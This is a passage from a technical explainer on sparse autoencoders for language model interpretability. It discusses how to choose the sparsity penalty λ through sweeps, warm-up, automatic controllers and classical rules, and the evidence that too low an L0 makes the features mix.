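| Normalised | 0.15 | 2.7 | 31.4 |
| Original | 5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Original | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

A λ of about 0.1 gave almost 3,000 active latents without normalisation and around 50 with it. The study calls normalisation critical because penalty weights in the usual range were far too weak without it, though judging by the converted values, a λ of about 3 would have worked on the original inputs in this layer. Normalising helps because the same λ then has a similar effect in every layer, and the study used 0.15 for all 24 of its SAEs.

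L0 rose from 42.9 to 53.2 when λ increased from 0.08 to 0.12. This may just be random variation between single runs, but even perfect training would not guarantee that L0 falls as λ rises. Perfect training guarantees this only for the L1 norm. Let E₁ and S₁ be the average squared error and average L1 norm of the best SAE for λ₁, and E₂ and S₂ those of the best SAE for a larger λ₂. Each SAE has the lowest loss for its own λ, so

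E₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁S₂

E₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ can't be larger than S₁. The first inequality then implies that E₂ can't be smaller than E₁. L0 does not appear in the loss, so it can rise or fall as λ increases. In the earlier example with three overlapping columns, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased the number of active latents from two to three.

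L0 can also change a lot while the loss barely changes. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

### How a sweep works

In a sweep, researchers train the same SAE several times and change only λ:

1. Choose values with a constant ratio between neighbours, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The right order of magnitude is often unknown, and equal steps would put most of the values at the top of the range. The largest useful λ, above which every latent is zero, gives an upper limit.
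2. Train one SAE for each value.
3. Measure L0, the squared error and loss recovered on data that was not part of the training set.
4. Plot L0 against the squared error and against loss recovered, and choose a point on the curve. If the points are too far apart, train more SAEs in between.

The training loss can't be used to compare SAEs trained with different values of λ, because changing λ changes what the loss measures. Once λ is fixed, the loss can guide other choices. Anthropic kept λ at 5 and used the loss to work out how best to divide a compute budget between more latents and more training steps.

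The formula for loss recovered compares three cross-entropy losses of the language model. Let C be its average loss with the original activations, C_SAE its loss when the reconstructions replace them, and C₀ its loss when zeros replace them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define loss recovered as

1 − (C_SAE − C)/(C₀ − C)

If C is 3.0, C_SAE is 3.2 and C₀ is 8.0, loss recovered is 96%, even though the 0.2 rise in loss makes the model's perplexity 22% higher. The score also depends heavily on C₀. If setting the activations to zero raised the loss only to 3.4, the same SAE would score 50%. Loss recovered is therefore useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations, but less useful for comparisons across layers or models.

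The table shows Anthropic's results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on small language models. An MLP is a model's feed-forward layer, and the residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
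| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

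In the one-layer model, lowering λ from 10 to 5 adds 19 active latents and raises loss recovered by 5 percentage points. Lowering it further to 2 adds another 61 active latents but raises loss recovered by only 1.9 points. Many researchers look for the point where lowering λ further raises loss recovered only slightly, although the choice also depends on how many active latents they want.

We can estimate the λ that gives a particular L0 by interpolating between two runs on logarithmic axes. For an L0 of 30 in the one-layer model, this gives a λ of about 6.5. The estimate applies only to those activations. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 divided L0 by 1.9 in the one-layer model, by 2.6 for the four-layer model's MLP and by 3.8 for its residual stream. So even with Anthropic's scaling of the inputs, the same λ does not produce the same sparsity for all activations.

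Sweeps are also the fairest way to compare two designs, because an SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs better whatever its design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore varied λ for both Gated and L1 SAEs and compared the whole curves. Some curves had kinks, which they attribute to difficulties in training. A single SAE may therefore look unusually good or bad because of its training run.

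### Published values

The published values of λ span several orders of magnitude, mostly because of differences in convention.

| Source | Penalty weight | Squared error | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 to 10, default 5 | summed | scaled to average length √n |
| Prasanth K | 0.15 | summed | scaled to average length 1 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 0.00001 to 0.00009 | averaged over dimensions, then divided by the average input length | not scaled to a fixed length |

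To compare these weights, we can convert each to its equivalent for inputs with an average length of 1. Anthropic's default of 5 becomes 5/√3584, or about 0.08, for the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B. This is close to the 0.15 that Prasanth K chose. In the loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, doubling the inputs doubles both terms, so λ does not need to change with the scale. A weight of 0.00005 in their loss corresponds to about 0.2 for inputs with 4,096 dimensions. The conversion reduces the gap between the largest and smallest of these weights from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of less than three.

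In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) used SAEs to find visual concepts in an image model's representations. They tried penalty weights of 0.00003, 0.00015, 0.0003, 0.0015 and 0.003, using a software library's version of the setup from *Towards Monosemanticity*. They chose the weight and learning rate that gave the lowest squared error on validation data.

That criterion is a poor way to choose λ if the aim is a sparse code. As the two inequalities above show, a larger λ can never reduce the squared error of a perfectly trained SAE on its training data, so the criterion favours the smallest value in the grid. On validation data, a larger λ could still give a lower error by reducing overfitting, and Gong and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on datasets that in some cases had only a few thousand images. But sparsity would then be a side effect. This may not matter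 much for their purposes, because a different algorithm computes the final sparse codes.

### Warming up λ

Most recipes start with λ at zero and raise it gradually, so that latents don't die early in training. At first, the dictionary columns point in random directions and almost all of the input is still unexplained. Training pushes an active latent down unless its column's projection onto the unexplained part is above λ/2. With Anthropic's scaling and λ = 5, this threshold is 2.5, while a random column's projection has a typical size of 1. If the projections follow a normal distribution, only about 0.6% exceed 2.5. Applying the full penalty from the first step would therefore push nearly every latent towards zero on nearly every input, and many could die.

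Anthropic raises λ linearly from zero over the first 5% of training (10,000 of 200,000 steps). At the end of training, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, meaning inactive on all of 10 million inputs, and the researchers no longer needed resampling or ghost gradients. Their previous setup often left many dead latents in large SAEs. However, they had also changed the initialisation, the penalty and other settings, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from raising λ gradually.

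Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a much longer warm-up, over the first third of training. This kept dead latents from becoming a problem, which is more direct evidence that warm-up helps, although they give no figures for training without it. No one seems to have compared a warm-up this long with a 5% one.

Chaudhry and colleagues warm up only their adaptive weights, so the penalty is at full strength from the start. On Llama 3.1 8B, they phased the weights in over the first 4,000 of 100,000 steps. They suspect that limited training data explains some of the remaining dead latents, since some latents may represent features too rare to appear often enough.

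### Adjusting λ automatically

Reaching a specific L0 with a sweep takes a lot of compute. Chaudhry and colleagues aimed for 32, 64 and 128 active latents on Llama and got 34.5, 68.8 and 125.8. They list the need to tune λ as a limitation compared with TopK, where the user chooses k directly. The user also chooses k for BatchTopK in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to a widely used software library, whereas JumpReLU still has a coefficient for its sparsity penalty. In a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a JumpReLU setup with two penalty weights.

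Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted to compare five designs at exactly the same L0, so they wrote a controller that changes λ during training. After the warm-up, it multiplies λ by a factor m, which it updates after every batch:

1. It smooths L0, because the value for a single batch is noisy. The new smoothed value is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the L0 of the current batch, which roughly averages over the last 100 batches.
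2. It computes the relative error e, which is the distance between the smoothed L0 and the target, divided by the target.
3. It estimates whether the smoothed L0 is rising or falling, again with some smoothing. If L0 is moving towards the target, it sets the gain g to 0.01. Otherwise g is 1.
4. It computes the size of the adjustment, Δ = 0.0003 · g · tanh(10e). The tanh function never exceeds 1, so λ can't change by more than 0.03% in one step.
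5. If L0 is too high, it multiplies m by 1 + Δ. If L0 is too low, it multiplies m by 1 − Δ. It keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

If L0 stays at twice the target, the relative error is 1. Since tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, λ grows by 0.03% per step and doubles in about 2,300 steps. The table shows how the adjustment shrinks near the target.

| Distance from target | Change in λ per step, L0 not approaching | Change in λ per step, L0 approaching |
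|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030% | 0.00030% |
| 10% | 0.023% | 0.00023% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

The reduced gain prevents overshooting. The encoder takes time to respond to a new λ, so L0 keeps falling after λ has stopped rising. If λ kept growing at full speed until L0 reached the target, L0 would fall well below it. With the reduced gain, doubling λ would take about 230,000 steps, which is longer than the training run of about 195,000. The controller therefore leaves λ almost unchanged while L0 is approaching the target and adjusts it faster again if L0 stalls or moves away.

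At full speed, m takes about 15,000 steps to rise from 1 to its upper limit of 100. The warm-up ends after about 65,000 steps, and the learning rate starts to fall about 65,000 steps later, so the controller has enough time to correct even a bad initial λ. But the initial λ must be within a factor of 100 of the right value, and someone still has to choose the target. For JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso skip the warm-up and start the controller immediately, with an initial penalty weight of 1.

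### Choosing λ by interpretability

L0 and reconstruction error only indirectly measure what most researchers want, latents that people can understand. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) instead chooses λ using a measure of interpretability. It trains TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models and adds an L1 penalty on the positive activations that TopK discards. The loss of an ordinary TopK SAE does not penalise large values of these activations. With the penalty, a latent should be strongly active on images where TopK selects it and close to zero elsewhere.

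For each image model, dataset and k, they train SAEs with different values of λ. On validation data, they discard every SAE that reconstructs worse than one with λ = 0, then choose the remaining SAE with the highest monosemanticity score. A latent's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it, where pairs that activate it strongly count more. The table shows the chosen values and the test results for k = 32 on Open Images, a large collection of photographs.

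| Image model | Chosen λ | Variance explained, without and with penalty | Monosemanticity, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0006 | 70.0%, 70.1% | 0.416, 0.445 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.0001 | 68.5%, 68.7% | 0.536, 0.546 |
| ViT | 0.001 | 65.9%, 65.8% | 0.189, 0.290 |

The improvement is large for ViT and small for SigLIP2. It probably doesn't come from selecting an SAE that scored well by chance, because the scores come from separate test images and improved over a broad range of λ. The monosemanticity score relies on the same image model whose activations the SAE is trained to reconstruct, so Jacquier and colleagues also checked how often the images that activate a latent belong to the same labelled category. They did not use this measure to choose λ, and it improved for all three models.

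The chosen λ varied by a factor of about 12 across models, datasets and values of k, even though the code was the same. For a second penalty, the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, it varied by a factor of 100. With this ratio, λ still depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all activations leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the squared error four times as large, so λ would have to be four times as large too.

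The method protects the latents in two ways. Training runs without the penalty for the first 10 of 50 epochs, so that the SAE first learns to reconstruct its inputs. After that, the penalty applies only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the current batch, because an unselected latent has no reconstruction gradient to oppose the penalty. Without this restriction, the number of dead latents in the CLIP SAE on Open Images rose from 40 to 2,514 at k = 32.

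The selection rule does not work directly for an ordinary L1 SAE. TopK limits the number of active latents even when λ is zero, so a TopK SAE without a penalty is a sensible baseline. An L1 SAE with λ = 0 has nothing to make it sparse and usually reconstructs its inputs better than any sparse version, so the rule would reject every useful λ. Researchers would first have to set a limit on lost accuracy, such as a minimum loss recovered, and then choose the most interpretable SAE that meets it.

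## How sparse should the activations be?

No one has a reliable formula for the right number of active latents. Classical rules for choosing λ depend on how noisy the inputs are, which we can't measure for a language model's activations. Many researchers therefore treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy. In recent experiments, some SAEs learned the wrong features when L0 was too low, which is evidence against this view. Those experiments did not include L1 SAEs.

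### Classical rules for λ

The classical rules assume that each input is a sparse signal plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension. For a dictionary with m columns of length 1, Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold of

σ√(2 ln m)

In the convention used here, λ is twice this threshold. For σ = 0.1 and 16,384 columns, the threshold is 0.44, so λ is 0.88.

This value, which statisticians call the universal threshold, is just high enough to keep out noise. The projection of pure noise onto a column follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With 16,384 columns and a threshold of 2σ, about 373 of these projections would exceed the threshold. At the universal threshold, which is 4.4σ here, an average of 0.09 would exceed it.

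The discrepancy principle instead chooses λ so that the reconstruction error matches the noise, which in n dimensions means a squared error of about nσ². As *Inverse Problem Approach for Non-Perturbative QCD* (2022) explains, a larger error means the solution underfits, and a smaller one means it has fitted some of the noise. *Iterative Refinement and Flexible Iteratively Reweighed Solvers for Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) applies the principle to sparse solutions, with an optional safety factor close to 1.

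Cross-validation doesn't need σ. It chooses the λ that best predicts data left out of the fit.

These rules can give very different values of λ. Suppose a dictionary has 768 perpendicular columns in 768 dimensions, σ is 0.1, and an input contains 34 features, each with a strength of 1. The table shows the λ that each rule gives. For cross-validation, we assume the goal is to predict a second noisy copy of the same signal.

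| Rule | λ | True latents active | False latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal threshold | 0.73 | 34 | 0.1 |
| Discrepancy principle | 0.33 | 34 | 35 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 | 34 | 84 |

Shrinkage causes the disagreement. At the universal threshold, each true latent loses 0.36, which raises the squared error to 11.9, compared with 7.7 from the noise alone. The discrepancy principle lowers λ until the error falls to 7.7, but the code then reconstructs some of the noise. Choosing λ for prediction gives an even smaller value, because shrinking the 34 strong latents less removes more error than the 84 weak false ones add.

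*The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) cites a 2006 proof by Leng, Lin and Wahba that the Lasso does not, in general, select the right variables consistently when λ is chosen for prediction accuracy. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* likewise reports that the best penalty for prediction does not consistently find the true model.

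Choosing λ by an SAE's reconstruction error favours the smallest value tried. With plentiful data, cross-validation does little to change this, because the encoder receives the same held-out inputs that the SAE has to reconstruct, so reproducing their noise still lowers the error.

The other two rules need a value for the noise level σ, but a language model computes its activations without measurement noise. An SAE's reconstruction error may include shrinkage, encoder errors and rare features that have no latent of their own. These aren't random noise, and they all depend on the SAE.

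Using the SAE's own error to estimate σ is circular, because the error depends on λ. In Anthropic's sweep on a one-layer model with 131,072 latents, the error at λ = 5 was 6.6% of the inputs' squared length. If we treat this as noise, σ is about 0.26 and the universal threshold implies λ ≈ 2.5. The error at λ = 2 was 3.1%, which implies λ ≈ 1.7.

### L0 as a free choice

Without a rule for how sparse the activations should be, researchers usually sweep the L1 weight. They expect an SAE with hundreds or thousands of active latents to be hard to interpret, but otherwise treat each point on the curve of L0 against reconstruction error as a valid compromise.

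How sparse the activations should be depends on their use. Someone who wants to read the latents needs only a few to be active per token, while someone who puts the reconstruction back into the language model needs it to be accurate. The curve of reconstruction error against sparsity is often smooth, with no obvious place to stop.

It is also unclear whether activations contain a definite number of features. A text about a poodle could contain one feature ("poodle") or three ("animal", "dog" and "poodle"). In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic researchers wrote that they did not really know what a feature is and found earlier definitions unsatisfying.

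### Can L0 be too low?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 can't be chosen freely, because an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong dictionary.

The first experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each occurred on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature, A, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

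They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the columns for the other four features each acquired a positive component of A. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the columns acquired a negative component. With no correlation, the columns did not mix features.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most subjects rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with that latent would also needlessly push the model away from Harry Potter.

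The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features are randomly correlated, and an average of 11 are active per input. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At an L0 of 18, it learned many features correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were worst affected.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compared the two by reconstruction error at this L0 would therefore choose a dictionary in which every latent is wrong over the correct one.

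### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have a strength of 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with B on another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The SAE can use only one latent per input.

If that latent's column is A, the SAE fails to reconstruct B whenever both features are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the column instead contains A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2, the error falls to 0.15. The SAE can reach zero error by using one latent for A and a second for A and B combined. This is the same merging as in feature absorption.

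Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for perpendicular features and TopK SAEs. They assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no biases. If some inputs contain more than k features, then tilting one column of the true dictionary slightly towards another feature lowers the expected error. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent moves away from it.

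The theorem does not explain all of the experimental results, though. Its formula predicts a positive tilt whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features showed no mixing and negatively correlated features showed negative mixing. A likely reason is the bias b, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can account for a feature's average contribution, leaving only departures from that average. Mixing then helps if B is more or less common than usual when A is active, and its sign matches the sign of the correlation.

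### Starting too sparse or too dense

It also matters whether training approaches the right L0 from above or below. In the model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps and then trained for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

They suggest that the mixed columns are a local minimum. At a low L0, training favours mixtures, and the SAE can't easily leave them once L0 rises. At a high L0, there is no comparable pressure towards one particular wrong solution.

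This fits the usual warm-up of λ in L1 SAEs, which generally moves training from dense codes to sparse ones. It also suggests that an automatic controller should keep L0 from falling far below its target, even briefly.

### Measuring similarity in the dictionary

We can't compare the dictionary with a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the dictionary's columns. This average reflects the whole dictionary, whereas the coherence μ is only the largest similarity.

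Mixing features should make columns more alike. Suppose two columns of length 1 represent different perpendicular features, but each also contains 0.3 of a third feature. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. For comparison, random pairs of directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03. If thousands of columns share components like this, the average rises noticeably.

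In the model with 50 features, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest close to the true L0 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs followed a similar pattern, and a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to 11.

The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the measure was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of the missing features. So even if a language model's activations contain a definite number of features, that number is not the right L0 for every SAE.

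### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. To test the latents, they trained classifiers on more than 100 labelled tasks, allowing each classifier to use only a few latents.

In both models, the average similarity between columns rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The classifiers also did best at an L0 of about 200. This agreement is useful evidence because the similarity measure doesn't use the labels. But good classification doesn't show that the latents match the model's own features.

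The upper limit was much less clear. The similarity measure had a distinct minimum for Llama, but in layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because each of its latents has its own threshold.

At an L0 of 750, the projections of inputs onto the columns suggested that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed. The same L0 may therefore be too high for some latents and too low for others.

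Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is usually too low. That is a broad conclusion from two small models, and they acknowledge that they tested only a few layers and assumed that features are linear directions. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, alongside other tests where labels are available. The measure requires a sweep over L0. An automatic version worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

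### Does the argument apply to L1?

BatchTopK leaves out some features completely. An L1 penalty does too, but it also leaves part of every active feature unexplained, so mixing columns can reduce the L1 loss even when L0 is correct.

Suppose two perpendicular features with a strength of 1 occur together on 5% of inputs, and each occurs alone on 10%. With ideal codes and no biases, tilting both columns slightly towards each other lowers the loss. When both features are present, each latent helps reconstruct the other's feature, and the penalty falls. When only one is present, a small tilt adds very little error.

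If both columns tilt by the same angle, the best angle is about 2.5 degrees for λ = 0.2 and 10 degrees for λ = 1. In both cases, exactly the right number of latents is active on every input. A correct L0 therefore doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary under L1, and a large λ can cause mixing without making L0 too low.

A large enough L1 penalty can also stop a latent from mixing features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two features. The first feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the second on 20% of the inputs that had the first and 10% of those that didn't. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the latent mixed the two features. With a weight of 0.1, it represented only the first, because a mixed latent would also have been active when the second feature occurred alone, which would have increased the penalty.

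A stronger penalty didn't help when the second feature occurred only with the first, because mixing the two features then caused no extra activations. It didn't help with negatively correlated features either, because a negative component doesn't make the latent active more often.

They also measured mixing in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old columns moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Old columns that had contained parts of the new features should lose those parts. L1 SAEs showed less mixing than BatchTopK SAEs. A very low L0 increased mixing for BatchTopK, but much less than having too few latents did.

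There is better evidence that an L1 SAE can be too dense. In Bal's toy model, the sparsest L1 SAEs recovered by far the most features. But L0 never fell below the true number of active features, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an L1 SAE is too sparse.

A direct test would be to repeat the language-model sweep with L1 SAEs. Until that is done, an L0 of 200 is a weak guide for them, because weakly active latents may inflate their L0.

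### False alarms and missed features

The best L0 also depends on whether missed or false activations matter more. A lower threshold makes a latent active on more of the inputs that contain its feature, which raises recall, but it also causes more false activations, which lowers precision.

Suppose a latent's projection averages 0 when the feature is absent and 4 when it is present, and interference makes it vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a feature that occurs on 1% of inputs with one that occurs on 10%.

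| Threshold λ/2 | Recall | Precision, 1% | F1, 1% | Precision, 10% | F1, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 30% | 0.46 | 83% | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 93% | 60% | 0.73 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 0.85 | 99% | 0.91 |
| 3.5 | 69% | 97% | 0.81 | >99% | 0.82 |

Of these thresholds, 3 is best for the rare feature and 2.5 for the common one. A rare feature needs a higher threshold because it is absent from more inputs, each of which could cause a false activation. The encoder can learn a different bias for each latent, but the L1 penalty uses the same λ for all latents, however rare their features are.

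Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off in SynthSAEBench, where higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Inputs there contain 34 features on average, but they used an L0 of 25 for several further tests because it suited most designs. A value below 34 makes sense because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as features.

### Description length

Description length, which came up earlier for merged latents, can also guide the choice of L0. If the receiver already has the dictionary, we have to state for each active latent which of the m latents it is and give its value. If each value takes B bits, the total is at most about

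L0 × (B + log₂ m)

*Interpretability as Compression* applies this to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, and gets 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate column for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that each input needs only one latent. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this case. The paper reports 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. Even the lower figure is more than the ordinary SAE needs, but the comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance.

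The formula strongly favours sparse codes because it leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Halving the GPT-2 SAE's L0 without increasing its error would shorten the description unless it took more than about 80 billion latents.

A better estimate uses how often each latent takes each value. To choose an SAE this way, *Interpretability as Compression* proceeds as follows:

1. Set a limit on the reconstruction error.
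2. Train SAEs of different widths and L0 that meet it.
3. Round the latents as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Calculate the average number of bits for each SAE and choose the smallest.

For SAEs trained on handwritten digits, the description was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents for nearly whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. The strokes seem the most useful parts, but these SAEs used BatchTopK and the images were simple, so the result may not hold for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty or on more complex data.

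An earlier experiment in Anthropic's May 2023 update applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to synthetic data and also counted the information in the dictionary. The researchers varied the penalty weight λ and the number of columns, and found the best trade-offs between information and error when the dictionary had the true number of columns. The experiment therefore identified the right width, but not a value of λ that would carry over to real activations.

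Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't determine L0 for an SAE of fixed width. The comparison requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, but changing L0 at a fixed width usually changes the error. Researchers therefore have to vary the width as well, so the sweep takes more compute. They also have to choose the error limit, and a looser limit allows a sparser SAE.
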